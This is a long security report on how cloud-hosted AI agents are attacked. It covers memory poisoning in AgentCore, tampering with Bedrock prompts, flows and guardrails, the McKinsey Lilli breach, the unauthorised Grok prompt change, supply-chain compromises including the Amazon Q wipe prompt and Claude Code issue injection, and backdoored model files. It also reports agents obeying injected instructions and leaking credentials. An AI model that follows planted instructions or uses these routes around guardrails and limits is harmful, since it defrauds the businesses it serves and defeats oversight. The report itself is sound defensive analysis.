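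In *AgentCore or AgentSore*, Torkura (2026) reproduced the chain in a real AWS account, using an attacking agent and a victim agent set up for the test. Torkura co-founded Mitigant, which sells simulated cloud attacks. A single request returned the victim agent's conversation history, which included API credentials and exchanges with customers. Torkura then added a record containing an instruction. AgentCore converted the record into a long-term memory, which the victim agent would read in later sessions. The attack took less than a minute, not counting agent setup.

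An attacker can also move beyond the first agent through a code interpreter, a sandbox in which an agent can run code it has written. An interpreter can have its own role. Because the generated role could use every interpreter in the account, an attacker could look for one with a more powerful role and run code there. Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore* notes that anyone who can invoke a custom interpreter can in effect use its role. As Torkura acknowledges, this helps the attacker only if the account has an interpreter with permissions that the first agent lacks. An interpreter can run without a role, in which case it holds no credentials to steal.

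The generated role could also call every other agent in the account. Suppose the shop has a second agent, a delivery agent that tells customers when their parcels will arrive. An attacker who controls the delivery agent can send requests to the refund agent, even though the delivery agent has no permission to issue refunds itself. These requests bypass the shop's website and therefore the customer sign-in, but the gateway would still reject any refund over €200. Unit 42 inferred this route from the policy, and Torkura later carried it out between the two test agents.

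Unit 42 reported the findings to AWS on 17 November 2025 and received clarifications on 28 January 2026. AWS said that the generated roles do not follow the principle of least privilege (giving an identity only the permissions its task needs) and "should never be used in a production system". It added a warning to its documentation that the roles are for development and testing.

This answer is clear and fits AWS's view that customers are responsible for permissions. In practice, though, a role that is too broad never causes an error, so if a test agent works well, nothing alerts its developer to replace the role before customers start using the agent. Neither Unit 42 nor Torkura measured how many production agents run under a generated role.

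An attacker also needs a way to take control of the first agent. Parizer and Peleg (2026), of the security company Varonis, presented one at a security conference in *Novel Bedrock Attack Techniques*, using a case about two invented companies. In the case, AgentCore hosts an MCP server with a flaw that lets an attacker make it send requests they choose. The intruder at Perplexity tried the same technique and failed. The server in the Varonis case runs under a role with too many permissions, and the attack, which also involves a code interpreter, ends with the attacker taking over the AWS account. The slides don't mention a reply from AWS.

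Parizer and Peleg advise companies to separate the permissions for deploying agents from those for running them. A deployment role has to create resources and attach roles to them, but an agent that answers customers does not. If the agent's role has these permissions, whoever controls the agent can create a new agent or interpreter under a more powerful role, which is the longer of BeyondTrust's two routes.

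### Whether Google and AWS have changed the defaults

Google has since made Vertex AI part of a larger product, Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, according to ITPro's *Google expands Gemini Enterprise, consolidates Vertex AI services to simplify agent deployment*. Agent Engine is now called Agent Runtime. According to Google Cloud's *Set up the environment*, agents still use the Reasoning Engine Service Agent by default, and agents on the service share this account.

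The same document now recommends an alternative called agent identity, which gives each agent its own identity. Each identity starts with permission to call models, write logs, and use the agent's own sessions, memories and sandboxes. An attacker who took over one such agent could not use these starting permissions to read another agent's memories or the project's storage buckets. Developers can grant further permissions, so the benefit depends on how much access they add.

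Agent identity also makes stolen tokens harder to use. Google ties each token to a certificate on the agent's machine, and Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* explains that Google's services reject the token if it arrives from elsewhere. Customers can switch this protection off, though Google strongly discourages it. The protection would have stopped an attacker who copied a token and used it on another computer, but it does not stop malicious code, such as a doctored tool, that sends requests from the agent's own machine. On the shop's agent, that code could still request refunds, because the agent's identity needs permission to do so.

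Ray clusters appear to get no such protection. Google Cloud lists four services that support agent identities, and Ray is not among them.

AWS has changed more, mostly by replacing the toolkit. AWS's *Runtime Permissions*, part of the toolkit's documentation, now directs new projects to the AgentCore CLI instead and advises developers to limit a production agent's role to specific models and the agent's own image repository. But roles that the toolkit has already generated stay in customers' accounts with the same permissions until someone edits or removes them.

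The new program, the AgentCore CLI, has not ended the use of broad permissions for convenience. An earlier version of AWS's manual warned that the policies the CLI creates are also for development and testing. The current version, *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime*, says no single least-privilege policy suits every project and tells customers to write narrower ones for production.

The current manual also contains a sample execution role with much narrower permissions than the one Unit 42 criticised. It cannot use memory stores or code interpreters, or call other agents, but it can still download every container image in the account and region. If a customer copies this role, an attacker who takes it over could therefore still carry out the first step of Unit 42's chain. The attacker could read other agents' code and find their memory identifiers, but could not use the identifiers with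 this role.

With either provider, code on the machine can therefore still use the agent's identity. Both now offer identities with narrower permissions than the ones the researchers attacked, but leave it to the customer to adopt them.

### How common excess permission is

Studies of default settings show what can go wrong in a new account, but not how companies set up their agents in practice. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* says that predefined roles often contain more permissions than the customer needs, which suggests that excess permissions are normal.

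The best available measurement concerns a different kind of program. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) covers 789 open-source applications built from 1,293 Lambda functions. Yeboah-Duako and Datta are at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and, unlike most researchers in this field, were not writing for a security vendor. They wrote a tool that reads each function's code, lists its calls to AWS services and works out which permissions those calls require. They counted any other permission the developer granted as excess.

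The paper reports excess permissions in 376 applications (47.7%). The median application had nine permissions and needed one. The averages are far higher because a few applications had wildcards that covered thousands of permissions, and the paper gives two different values for these averages. Nearly 80% of the applications used wildcards for resources, though some of these wildcards covered only resources whose names began with a particular prefix.

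Much of the excess came from developers writing a single policy for all of an application's functions, which they did in 88.6% of the applications. In one task-management application, each of the five functions needed only one database permission. The shared policy gave each function six, so the function that lists tasks could also delete them.

The tool can miss calls that a function makes through third-party libraries and so count a necessary permission as excess. It also keeps some permissions that it cannot link to a particular call if they seem consistent with what the function does, so it may leave excess permissions in place. To check the results, the researchers cut the permissions of several applications to the level the tool recommended, ran their functions, and found one failure that the cuts had caused. Many tests on real AWS could not run because of deployment problems, so this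 check is encouraging but small.

These figures are only indirect evidence about agents. The sample is public code, much of which may never have handled a real customer's data, and a company with a security team might write tighter policies. It also covers only AWS applications whose developers used one deployment framework and declared permissions in its configuration file.

A more basic difference is that a function's code determines which calls it can make, so the permissions it needs are fixed in advance, while an agent's model chooses among tools as it runs. A developer who can't predict these choices may grant permissions for everything the agent might do, which would make excess permissions more common among agents than among functions. But a well-designed agent could need very few permissions, because the functions behind its tools can hold the powerful ones instead, as they do in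 the shop.

In that design, the shop's refund function is the kind of program that Yeboah-Duako and Datta examined. Most functions in their sample shared a policy with other functions. If the refund function shares one with the shop's other functions, a function that only looks up delivery dates may also be able to read the payment key.

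## How attackers change an agent's instructions, workflow and safety filters

An attacker who can edit an agent's instructions doesn't need to steal its identity, because the agent uses its own permissions to follow the new instructions.

There is little evidence on such edits. It consists of a vendor's study of Amazon Bedrock, a conference case about fictional companies, an unsolicited test of a consulting firm's assistant, and one real incident, in which someone changed the Grok chatbot's prompt.

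### Where the settings are stored and when an edit takes effect

In conventional software, developers usually change a business rule by editing code, which a build system then tests and releases. Much of an agent's behaviour depends instead on text and settings that the program reads while it runs, so editing a sentence can change how the agent treats the next customer without any new code. Staff can correct a badly worded instruction in minutes, but an attacker's edit may also skip the tests and approvals that a code change would go through.

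Bedrock keeps an agent's instructions and tools in the agent's record, sequences of steps in flows, and filters in guardrails. Each of these is a separate resource in the customer's account. Several applications can also share a stored prompt. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Prompt Management is now generally available* (2024), the prompt can include a system prompt, tool settings and a choice of model, and an application runs it by giving its identifier.

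How soon an attacker's edit reaches customers depends on which copy of the agent the application uses. AWS's *Deploy an agent* explains that edits to a Bedrock agent change only a working draft. Production applications call an alias, which points to a version, a snapshot that nobody can edit. Customers therefore keep getting the old instructions until someone points the alias at a new version. Every agent also has a test alias that points to the draft, so an application that calls the test alias gets the edits without that step.

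Guardrails and shared prompts also have drafts and versions. AWS's *Deploy your guardrail* and *Deploy a prompt to your application using versions in Prompt management* tell customers to create a version for production. But according to AWS's *GuardrailConfiguration*, the guardrail setting accepts either a version number or the word DRAFT. If the shop's application uses the draft, anyone who can edit it can change the filter on live requests.

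### XM Cyber's study of Bedrock

In March 2026, Eli Shparaga of XM Cyber described eight "validated attack vectors" in Bedrock in an article contributed to The Hacker News. The researchers mapped what an attacker with a particular permission could reach from each Bedrock component. One vector concerns logs, two knowledge bases, and one the code of the functions that agents call. In the other four, the attacker changes an agent, a flow, a guardrail or a shared prompt.

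The word "validated" suggests that the researchers carried out the attacks in test accounts, but the article describes no test set-up or results and includes no reply from AWS. For technical details, it refers readers to a longer XM Cyber guide, *Building and Scaling Secure Agentic AI Applications in AWS Bedrock*. The article is best read as a list of what certain permissions allow. All four of these vectors use Bedrock's features as AWS designed them, so AWS has no flaw to repair. AWS's manuals show that some of the attacks need more steps than the article mentions.

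An attacker with permission to update an agent can rewrite its base prompt, for example to make it reveal its instructions and the descriptions of its tools. With a further permission, the attacker can also attach a new tool that runs code of their choice. The agent might then change a database or create user accounts while appearing to do ordinary work.

The article does not mention the alias. The edit changes only the draft, so the next customer's request normally still goes to the old version. *AWS Bedrock Agent or Action Group Manipulation*, a detection rule from the security software vendor Elastic, adds that someone must prepare the edited draft before it can go live, so the attacker needs permission to prepare the draft and to update the alias. This is a small obstacle if the same role holds all these permissions, since AWS automatically creates a new version when someone updates an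 alias without choosing a version.

Elastic recommends giving these permissions only to a few administrative roles. The shop could also separate them, so that whoever edits the draft cannot publish it. An attacker would then have to compromise two identities. An AgentCore agent on the default endpoint lacks this protection because the endpoint updates itself, with no separate publishing step. If an attack succeeds, the shop can pause its agent or point the alias back to an earlier version.

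**Editing a workflow.** An attacker with permission to update a flow can add a step that copies customers' messages and the agent's replies to storage the attacker controls, while the flow otherwise works as before. The attacker can also change the conditions that enforce business rules. For example, if the shop's flow sent refunds above €100 to an employee for approval, the attacker could raise the threshold to €200, and a €180 refund would then go out without anyone reviewing it. Finally, the attacker can replace the flow's encryption key with their own, which could let them lock the shop out of the flow's saved data.

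Anyone with a single permission can edit the conditions in a flow, although Shparaga calls them "hardcoded authorization checks". Restricting that permission would help, as would repeating the important checks in the refund function, which a change to the flow does not affect.

**Editing a guardrail.** An attacker with permission to update a guardrail can lower its filters' thresholds or delete entries from its list of forbidden topics. The change affects the next request if the application uses the guardrail's draft, but if it uses a numbered version, the change has no effect until someone switches the application to a version that includes it. To misuse the agent, the attacker still has to get a malicious message or document to the model, which the guardrail might otherwise have blocked. When Unit 42 attacked Bedrock agents in its own test accounts, the agents revealed their instructions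 and called tools with the attacker's inputs. Turning on Bedrock's filter for prompt attacks stopped this.

An attacker with the necessary permission can delete a guardrail. Shparaga does not say whether an application that refers to a deleted guardrail then runs without a filter or stops working. If the agent stopped working, the shop would probably notice, so deletion may be a poor choice for an attacker who wants to stay hidden.

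AWS offers two controls that can help protect guardrails. The first, announced in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (2025), is a condition that makes Bedrock reject any request that does not use a specified guardrail. If the condition checks only the guardrail's identifier, Bedrock would still accept a guardrail whose draft an attacker had weakened. The second, announced in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026), lets a company's central management account impose a guardrail on all the company's other accounts. According to AWS's *Using resource-based policies for guardrails*, the sharing policy can let those accounts read and apply the guardrail but not change it. With that policy, even an administrator of the shop's production account could not weaken the guardrail without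 also getting into the management account.

**Editing a shared prompt.** An attacker with permission to update a stored prompt can add instructions, such as to ignore the rules on personal data or to put a link to the attacker's website in every answer. The edit can affect every agent and flow that uses the prompt. A stored prompt can also contain tool settings and a choice of model, so the attacker may be able to change those too.

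Shparaga's warning that anything calling a poisoned prompt is "immediately subverted" applies only to applications that use the draft. A saved version is a snapshot, so an application that requests one keeps the old text unless the attacker also changes which version it requests. Requesting a specific version is therefore an easy defence, provided that different people control the prompt and the application's settings.

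### A guardrail from a development account

Large companies often divide their AWS resources among several accounts, which together form an organisation. Developers experiment in one account while a separate production account serves customers. Controls in the development account are usually looser, which is reasonable as long as nothing there can affect production.

AWS lets an account share a guardrail with its whole organisation, but not with outsiders. Anyone who applies the guardrail from another account needs permission to do so, and the guardrail's own policy must also grant access. Parizer and Peleg of Varonis presented a case in which the policies in both accounts grant too much access, so a production request can use a permissive guardrail from the development account instead of the secure one.

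The attacker still needs a way to make or alter production requests, because sharing a guardrail doesn't force any application to use it. The TROOPERS conference abstract *Novel attack techniques targeting the underlying infrastructure of Bedrock applications* (2026) promises access to production data from development accounts. It also claims that attackers are already exploiting poorly secured AI deployments, but names no incident. The case is at most a laboratory demonstration, because its companies are invented and no results have been published.

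Parizer and Peleg recommend using permission policies to require specific guardrails in production. The condition AWS introduced in 2025 does this, and it works well here because the substitute guardrail has a different identifier.

### McKinsey's Lilli

All the attacks on Bedrock require the attacker to have a permission in the victim's cloud, but a company that keeps its prompts in an application's database may be exposed to attackers with no cloud access.

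On 28 February 2026, the security startup CodeWall directed its automated attack agent at Lilli, an internal AI assistant that the consulting firm McKinsey provides to more than 43,000 employees. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent found public documentation for over 200 endpoints (addresses where Lilli's software accepts requests), 22 of which required no sign-in.

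One of the 22 wrote employees' searches to the database. It handled the search text safely but copied the names of the data fields straight into a database command. The agent could therefore put its own commands in those names, a decades-old technique called SQL injection. It made 15 attempts, learning from the error messages, before live data came back. CodeWall says its agent could read and write the entire production database within two hours. Paul Price, CodeWall's founder, told The Stack that the attack used $20 worth of model time.

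The database contained Lilli's system prompts, including the rules on what it should refuse. CodeWall argues that an attacker could have rewritten the prompts with a single command, perhaps to distort financial advice or to slip confidential information into answers that consultants would pass on to clients.

Several commentaries, including Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026), mention 95 writable system prompts. CodeWall's own description is less definite. CodeWall counts 95 "configs", a category that covers both system prompts and model settings, and says separately that its agent could write to the database that held the prompts.

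CodeWall reports reading live records but does not claim to have changed any prompt, so the rewritten prompts are hypothetical. McKinsey confirmed that a vulnerability existed. In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), the security analyst Edward Kiledjian finds the vulnerability credible but the claimed scale poorly supported. CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof, and its largest figures, such as 46.5 million chat messages, could include everything that was reachable rather than only what the agent retrieved. Kiledjian also rejects CodeWall's claim that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail", because that depends on how the owner set up database logging and version records.

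McKinsey told The Stack that it fixed the problem within hours, and that an investigation with an outside forensics firm found no evidence that the researcher or anyone else without authorisation had accessed client data or confidential client information. This reply does not rule out that CodeWall read employees' records, and it does not mention the prompts.

Whether McKinsey authorised the test is also disputed. Price says McKinsey's public policy on reporting vulnerabilities counts as permission, and that McKinsey's staff corrected CodeWall's article before publication. Kiledjian replies that such a policy does not automatically allow someone to search a production database. CodeWall also had a commercial motive, since it sells such automated attacks as a testing service. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* describes the hack as also being a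 way to promote the company.

Michael D'Angelo, co-founder of the AI-testing company Promptfoo, argues in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that this was an ordinary application flaw. The attacker got in through missing sign-in checks and an unsafe database command, not by tricking the model. AI affected only the possible consequences. Because Lilli's prompts were editable data, an attacker with write access to the database could have controlled its answers.

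D'Angelo's view fits the evidence. Ordinary web security would have kept the agent out, but tighter permissions for McKinsey's cloud administrators would not have helped, because the attack worked through an application that was supposed to write to the database. A company can limit the damage from the next such flaw by storing its prompts where the application can read but not write them. Wharton recommends version records, integrity checks and a way to undo unauthorised changes. An integrity check could compare each prompt with an approved copy before the model receives it, but that copy has to be stored where the same flaw wouldn't give an attacker access.

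### The change to Grok's prompt

A single edit to a prompt can affect many of a chatbot's replies. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed its prompt there without authorisation. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to the xAI statement that VentureBeat reprinted. Grok then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to people who had asked about unrelated matters.

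xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, and said that the person had circumvented it. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock. It did not say who made the change, what exactly the new text was or how it got past the review.

The promise about employees suggests that an insider made the change, not an intruder who had broken into xAI's cloud. Grok's replies to users blamed a "rogue employee", but a chatbot's replies are not evidence of who edited its prompt. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February 2025, when Grok briefly censored some sources. Even after that episode, xAI evidently had no technical barrier to prevent changes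 without review.

People noticed the May change quickly because Grok's answers were public and obviously off-topic. An attacker who wanted money would make a less noticeable change. If the shop's agent stopped asking for photographs of broken goods, its replies would still be polite and relevant, and most customers would have no reason to complain.

### A prompt edit at the shop

Suppose an attacker gains permission to update the refund agent, and the shop's website uses the endpoint that follows the newest version. The attacker replaces the instructions to follow the refund policy and never refund more than €200 with an instruction to grant every refund request in full. An accomplice who has bought a €900 laptop then requests a refund without claiming that the laptop is faulty.

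The model may refuse an order to pay everyone who asks for a refund. It still retrieves from the knowledge base the refund policy, which says goods must be damaged, so it might follow that policy or ask the customer for more information. Developers also train models not to help with obvious fraud, and such an order looks suspicious.

But the shop can't rely on the model to refuse. The same model may refuse one request and grant the next, and the attacker can keep rewording the prompt. The attacker could make the instruction more plausible by writing that the shop is running a goodwill campaign this month and has suspended the usual conditions. Shops do run such campaigns, and the model has no independent way to check the claim.

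If the model agrees to the €900 refund, whether the payment goes through depends on where the shop enforces its limit. If the limit was only a sentence in the system prompt, the edit removed it. A content filter would probably not stop the payment, because a polite message about a refund contains nothing harmful. The €200 rule at the gateway would stop it if the refund call has to go through the gateway, because AWS evaluates such rules outside the agent's code.

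Even then, the attacker can steal smaller amounts. Because the rule applies to each call separately, the model could split the laptop refund into five payments of €180. To prevent this, the refund function could add up earlier refunds on the same order and refuse any payment that takes the total above €200.

The gateway rule also offers no protection if the role that maintains the prompt can edit it, because an attacker who controls that role can change both. Using separate roles prevents this, unless the intruder has administrator rights over the whole account, as in the Sysdig case. The shop would then need a limit outside its cloud account, such as a refund cap set with the payment company and protected by a different login.

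## How attackers replace the code and model files an agent loads

A rewritten prompt works only if the model follows it. Replacing the agent's code doesn't depend on the model's compliance, because the machine runs whatever program it loads. This kind of attack is also better documented. Criminals were tampering with software on its way to users long before AI agents existed, and in July 2025 someone added a destructive instruction to AWS's coding assistant in the same way.

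### From the repository to the running agent

The invented shop's developers keep the agent's code in a repository, a store that records every change. When they approve a change, a build service fetches the code and follows the build instructions in it. The service uses whatever the repository contains, regardless of who put it there.

The build also downloads packages (ready-made software) from public registries such as PyPI, the main registry for Python. Anyone with the publisher's credentials can upload a new version of a package. If the shop's build is set to use the newest version, it will install that upload the next time it runs.

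The build service then packs everything into a container image or an archive and stores it in an image registry or a storage bucket. The cloud platform starts the agent from that copy without comparing it with the source code. It gives the process the agent's role, whatever code the process contains. If the agent uses its own model file, the process usually loads it by name or address.

People mostly review code before it is merged into the main branch. An attacker who tampers with it later, in the build service, the package registry or the storage bucket, avoids that review.

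### Amazon Q Developer

Amazon Q Developer, AWS's coding assistant, is available as an extension for the Visual Studio Code editor. AWS develops the extension in a public GitHub repository, where anyone can propose a change through a pull request. AWS's build service, CodeBuild, can build pull requests automatically, which runs a stranger's code on a machine that holds a token for the repository.

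In a bulletin on CodeBuild, AWS (2025) reports that an attacker extracted a token from the build machine's memory that gave access to the repositories of the AWS Toolkit for Visual Studio Code and the AWS SDK for .NET. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the token was "inappropriately scoped", and the attacker used it to commit malicious code to the extension's repository. The release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0, which went out to users.

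The malicious code contained a prompt for the assistant. According to iTnews' *Code syntax error prevented hacked AWS AI dev extension from running*, the prompt described the assistant as an AI agent with access to files and the command line, and gave it the goal of returning the computer to "a near-factory state" and deleting cloud resources. An agent that followed the prompt could have used any cloud login on the developer's machine.

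A syntax error prevented this. AWS inspected the code and concluded that it had failed to run and had not changed any services or customer environments. AWS revoked and replaced the credentials, removed the malicious code, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released 1.85.0. It told users to remove any copies of 1.84.0.

Others have questioned parts of this account. The cloud security company Wiz writes in *CodeBreach* that the payload executed on users' machines but failed because of a typo. The two versions may describe the same event, if the added code started but broke before the agent did anything. The attacker told 404 Media, which broke the story, that the code was never able to wipe a machine. Corey Quinn, a commentator on AWS, pointed out in The Stack that the prompt told the agent to record its deletions in a file on the user's computer, where AWS could not see it. That is a fair objection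 to claims based on monitoring, but AWS based its conclusion on reading the code. None of these critics names a user who lost data.

Michael Bargury, co-founder of the agent security company Zenity, considers the attacker sophisticated despite the crude prompt. The attacker waited for a Sunday, worked through an AWS automation account and kept the prompt out of the main branch by adding only the code that downloaded it. Bargury argues that the attacker could have used the same access to put a back door on every machine that used these AWS tools.

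This real intrusion came closer to making a victim's agent do damage than any of the cloud break-ins described earlier. It differs from the full cloud-to-agent path in its starting point and its target, because the attacker started with a public pull request and targeted an assistant on developers' computers, not an agent serving customers. But the build system and release process delivered the attacker's change just as they would have delivered it to a production agent.

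AWS has since made it harder to read credentials from a build machine's memory. But it warns that a contributor's code can reach anything the build environment can reach, and strongly recommends against automatically building pull requests from people the owner does not trust.

### Who may start an automated job

The attack prompted Wiz to look at how other AWS repositories restricted their builds. Four of them were set to build pull requests only from approved GitHub accounts, listed by account number, but the filter accepted any number that contained an approved one. For example, if 123456 was on the list, account 991234567 would also pass.

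GitHub assigns account IDs in sequence, and Wiz estimated that a new ID containing a given six-digit ID came up about every five days. In August 2025, its researchers timed a burst of automated account registrations to obtain a suitable ID. They then submitted a pull request that fixed a real bug but also added a package that extracted the repository token during the build. The memory protection that AWS had added after the Amazon Q incident did not cover the process from which they read the token.

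The token gave Wiz administrator rights over the repository of AWS's JavaScript SDK, a code library that the AWS web console uses. The researchers stopped there and reported the flaw. AWS corrected the filters within 48 hours and found in its logs that nobody else had exploited them. AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) confirms that the problem affected four repositories. The researchers' test, on a live system, shows that the earlier repair helped little while strangers could still start a build.

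When the automated job is an agent, a stranger may not need to submit any code. Anthropic offers an action, a reusable step in GitHub's automation, that runs its coding agent Claude Code inside a repository. The agent can sort bug reports or write code. It has write access to the repository by default, so the action is supposed to respond only to users who also have write access.

The security researcher RyotaK (2026), in *Poisoning Claude Code*, describes a way around this check:

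1. The attacker registers a GitHub App, an automated account that anyone can create, and uses it to open an issue (a bug report or request) in someone else's public repository.
2. The action lets the app through without looking at its permissions. The check treats every app as trusted, although the repository's owner may never have installed it.
3. The agent reads the issue, which contains instructions disguised as an error message, and follows them. It copies credentials from its own process into the issue, where the attacker can read them.
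4. The attacker exchanges these credentials for a token that can change the repository's code.

Anthropic used a similar workflow in the action's own repository. An attacker could therefore have changed the action, and any repository that had not pinned an exact version would have loaded the altered one the next time it ran the action. RyotaK made a test commit to show that the attack worked and reported it on 12 January 2026. Anthropic fixed the check four days later, closed several related leaks over the following months, and paid RyotaK $4,800.

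RyotaK also found that Anthropic's example configuration let any GitHub user start the agent. Anthropic described this setting as risky in its documentation, but many repositories had copied the example. Attackers exploited variants of this mistake before RyotaK's article appeared, including one in February 2026 at Cline, an open-source coding agent. According to *Clinejection*, by adnanthekhan, between 21 December 2025 and 9 February 2026 anyone with a GitHub account could have used the agent that sorted Cline's bug reports to compromise Cline's production releases and replace the coding agent that users ran.

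### The March 2026 package compromises

Companies write only part of the code their agents run, and much of the rest comes from packages. Google researchers told Infosecurity Magazine that these packages probably get less scrutiny now because AI assistants let developers work faster.

In March 2026 the criminal group UNC6780, which calls itself TeamPCP, compromised several widely used developer tools in one week. The group compromised Trivy, Aqua's tool for scanning software for security flaws, on 19 March, tools from the security company Checkmarx on 23 March, and LiteLLM on 24 March. Aqua had disclosed an earlier break-in on 1 March and had replaced its credentials over several days. In Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026), Aqua explains that the attacker could have used a token that still worked to steal the new credentials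 as Aqua issued them.

LiteLLM lets a program use models from many providers through one interface, so it often runs in an environment that holds the keys for all of them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says its developers believe the attacker got the credentials to publish their package through Trivy, which they used to check their builds. The attacker uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI without going through LiteLLM's build system. The malicious code was not in the public source code, so a customer who reviewed that code would not have discovered the attack.

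PyPI blocked the versions after about 40 minutes. By then, a company could have installed one unintentionally, for example because its agent framework depended on LiteLLM without specifying a version. LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected because it specifies the exact versions of the packages it uses.

The malicious versions collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets. Google calls the group's credential stealer SANDCLOCK and reports that the group made money from stolen credentials by partnering with ransomware and extortion gangs. The security company Hudson Rock later analysed a 153 GB archive from the LiteLLM attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung and Cisco, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). A single employee's key might be enough to put a company's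 domain in the archive, so a domain's presence there does not show how far the attackers got into that company.

Australian police estimate that TeamPCP affected more than 1,000 organisations and stole over 500,000 credentials across its whole campaign. Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026) reports that police charged two men from Western Australia in August, accusing them of belonging to the group.

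Trend Micro, the company behind TrendAI, says the campaign did not specifically target AI infrastructure. LiteLLM was one of many tools it affected. The published accounts describe theft but no changes to agents' behavior. However, when an agent uses LiteLLM as a library, LiteLLM runs inside the agent's process, so malicious code in it that could read the agent's keys could also have altered the agent's requests to tools.

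Attackers compromised LiteLLM again on 21 October 2026. This time the company's own release pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version (LiteLLM, 2026), despite the security the company had added after March. A customer who checked the signature would have found it valid, because a signature shows which system released a file, not whether its contents are safe.

The October attack also reached container images, including the one labelled "latest". Container images had been the safer choice in March. The malware ran whenever Python started on an affected machine, even if no program there used LiteLLM. Help Net Security reports that about four and a half hours after the first thefts, the attacker was testing whether stolen AWS credentials gave access to models on Bedrock. Like the thieves in the earlier cloud intrusions, this attacker seems to have wanted access to models more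 than to agents.

### Staging buckets and saved agents

An agent's code may sit in a storage bucket between the build and the first run. AWS's *CVE-2026-4269* (2026) warns that versions of the AgentCore starter toolkit before 0.1.13 did not verify who owned this bucket, so a remote attacker could inject code during the build and have it run on AgentCore. The same toolkit also generated the overly broad roles that Unit 42 criticised.

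The notice does not describe the attack in detail, but NVD's *CVE-2026-4269* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, gives Amazon's two labels for the weakness: unverified ownership and predictable identifiers. These labels suggest that an attacker could predict the name of the bucket the toolkit will use and create it first in their own account. Bucket names have traditionally been unique across all AWS customers, so the toolkit would then use the attacker's bucket as if it belonged to the customer, and the attacker could swap the code before the build service reads it.

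On this reading, the attacker needs no permission in the victim's account. In XM Cyber's attack on Google's Agent Engine, by contrast, a public bucket was useful only to someone who could already update the agent. The flaw affected only people who built the toolkit after 24 September 2025. AWS told customers to upgrade, and its notice mentions no real attacks. Upgrading protects future builds, but if an attacker had already altered an agent, the customer would also have to rebuild it from clean code.

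Some platforms store an agent in serialized form, as a saved copy of the program's objects that the platform later loads to run the agent. Unit 42 found such a copy in its Vertex AI study. Python's usual serialization format, pickle, can contain instructions that the computer runs while loading the file. Anyone who can overwrite the file can therefore run code under the agent's identity before the agent receives any messages. Developers are also unlikely to notice the change, because they cannot read a pickle file as they would source code.

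### Replacing the refund function

An attacker can also replace the code behind one of the agent's tools without changing the agent's own program. XM Cyber's study of Bedrock, published in The Hacker News, lists this as one of eight attacks. The attacker needs permission to update the code of the Lambda function that the agent calls. The attacker in the Sysdig case used the same permission to become an administrator.

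A variant targets a layer, a bundle of shared code that several functions can load. The article mentions only the permission to publish a layer, but a function keeps using the layer version named in its settings. The attacker must also change those settings or wait for a developer to move the function to the new version.

Suppose an attacker with this permission replaces the shop's refund function. An accomplice orders a €45 kettle and a €900 laptop together, then reports that the kettle arrived broken. The agent looks up the policy and the order and requests a refund of €45. The gateway compares €45 with its €200 limit and lets the call through. The altered function sends the payment service a request to refund the full €945, but returns a result to the agent showing a refund of €45.

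The agent made the right decision and sent a proper call, so a better prompt or a stricter guardrail would not have helped. The gateway's limit did not help either, because it applies to the agent's request and not to what the function does next. Even a running total of refunds on each order fails if the attacker replaced the function that keeps the total.

A cap set with the payment company would still work. The shop could also discover the theft by comparing the payment company's records with the agent's logs, which would show only an ordinary €45 refund. The simplest protection is to let very few identities update the refund function. This is often easier than restricting who can edit documents or prompts, because a working refund function rarely needs to change.

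### Model files

A model file consists mainly of weights, the numbers set in training that determine the model's output, but some files can also contain code. Developers have long saved models in pickle, the format some platforms also use for agents, and loading a pickle file runs any code its maker put in it. An attacker's code then runs with the identity of the machine that loads the model, and the model may still answer normally afterwards. Newer formats such as safetensors remove this danger by storing only the numbers and a description of them.

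An attacker can get a malicious model loaded without breaking into anything if the victim identifies the model only by name. Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, identifies each model by its author and title. In *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025), Unit 42 showed that when an author deleted their account, someone else could register the abandoned name and upload a different model under it. Google's and Microsoft's model catalogues still listed some of these names. In a laboratory demonstration, Unit 42 registered them, deployed its own models through the catalogues, and gained remote access to the machines that ran them. Google responded by scanning its catalogue daily for models whose original authors had gone. A company can protect itself by requesting an exact version of a model or by keeping its own copy.

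The embedded access token that TrendAI describes exposed Wondershare RepairIt, an application that uses AI to repair photos and videos, to a similar attack (CVE-2025-10643). RepairIt automatically downloaded its models from storage that the token gave write access to, so an attacker could have replaced a model and users' computers would have downloaded it. TrendAI reported the problem in April 2025 and had received no reply from Wondershare when it published its findings that September. RepairIt is not an agent, but an agent that loads its model from storage that an attacker can overwrite has the same weakness.

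Changed weights are harder to detect than added code because the file contains nothing for a malware scanner to find. An attacker could train a copy of a model to behave normally except when a message contains a particular phrase, then replace the original with that copy. Ordinary tests would miss the difference unless they included the phrase.

Such a trigger can require few training examples. In an experiment published in October 2025 by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, about 250 doctored documents in the training data were enough to make models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. The number was about the same for every model size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. The researchers chose a harmless effect, and the result does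 not show that 250 documents could teach a model to approve false refunds. But an attacker who can overwrite a company's model file could train their own copy on as many examples as they liked.

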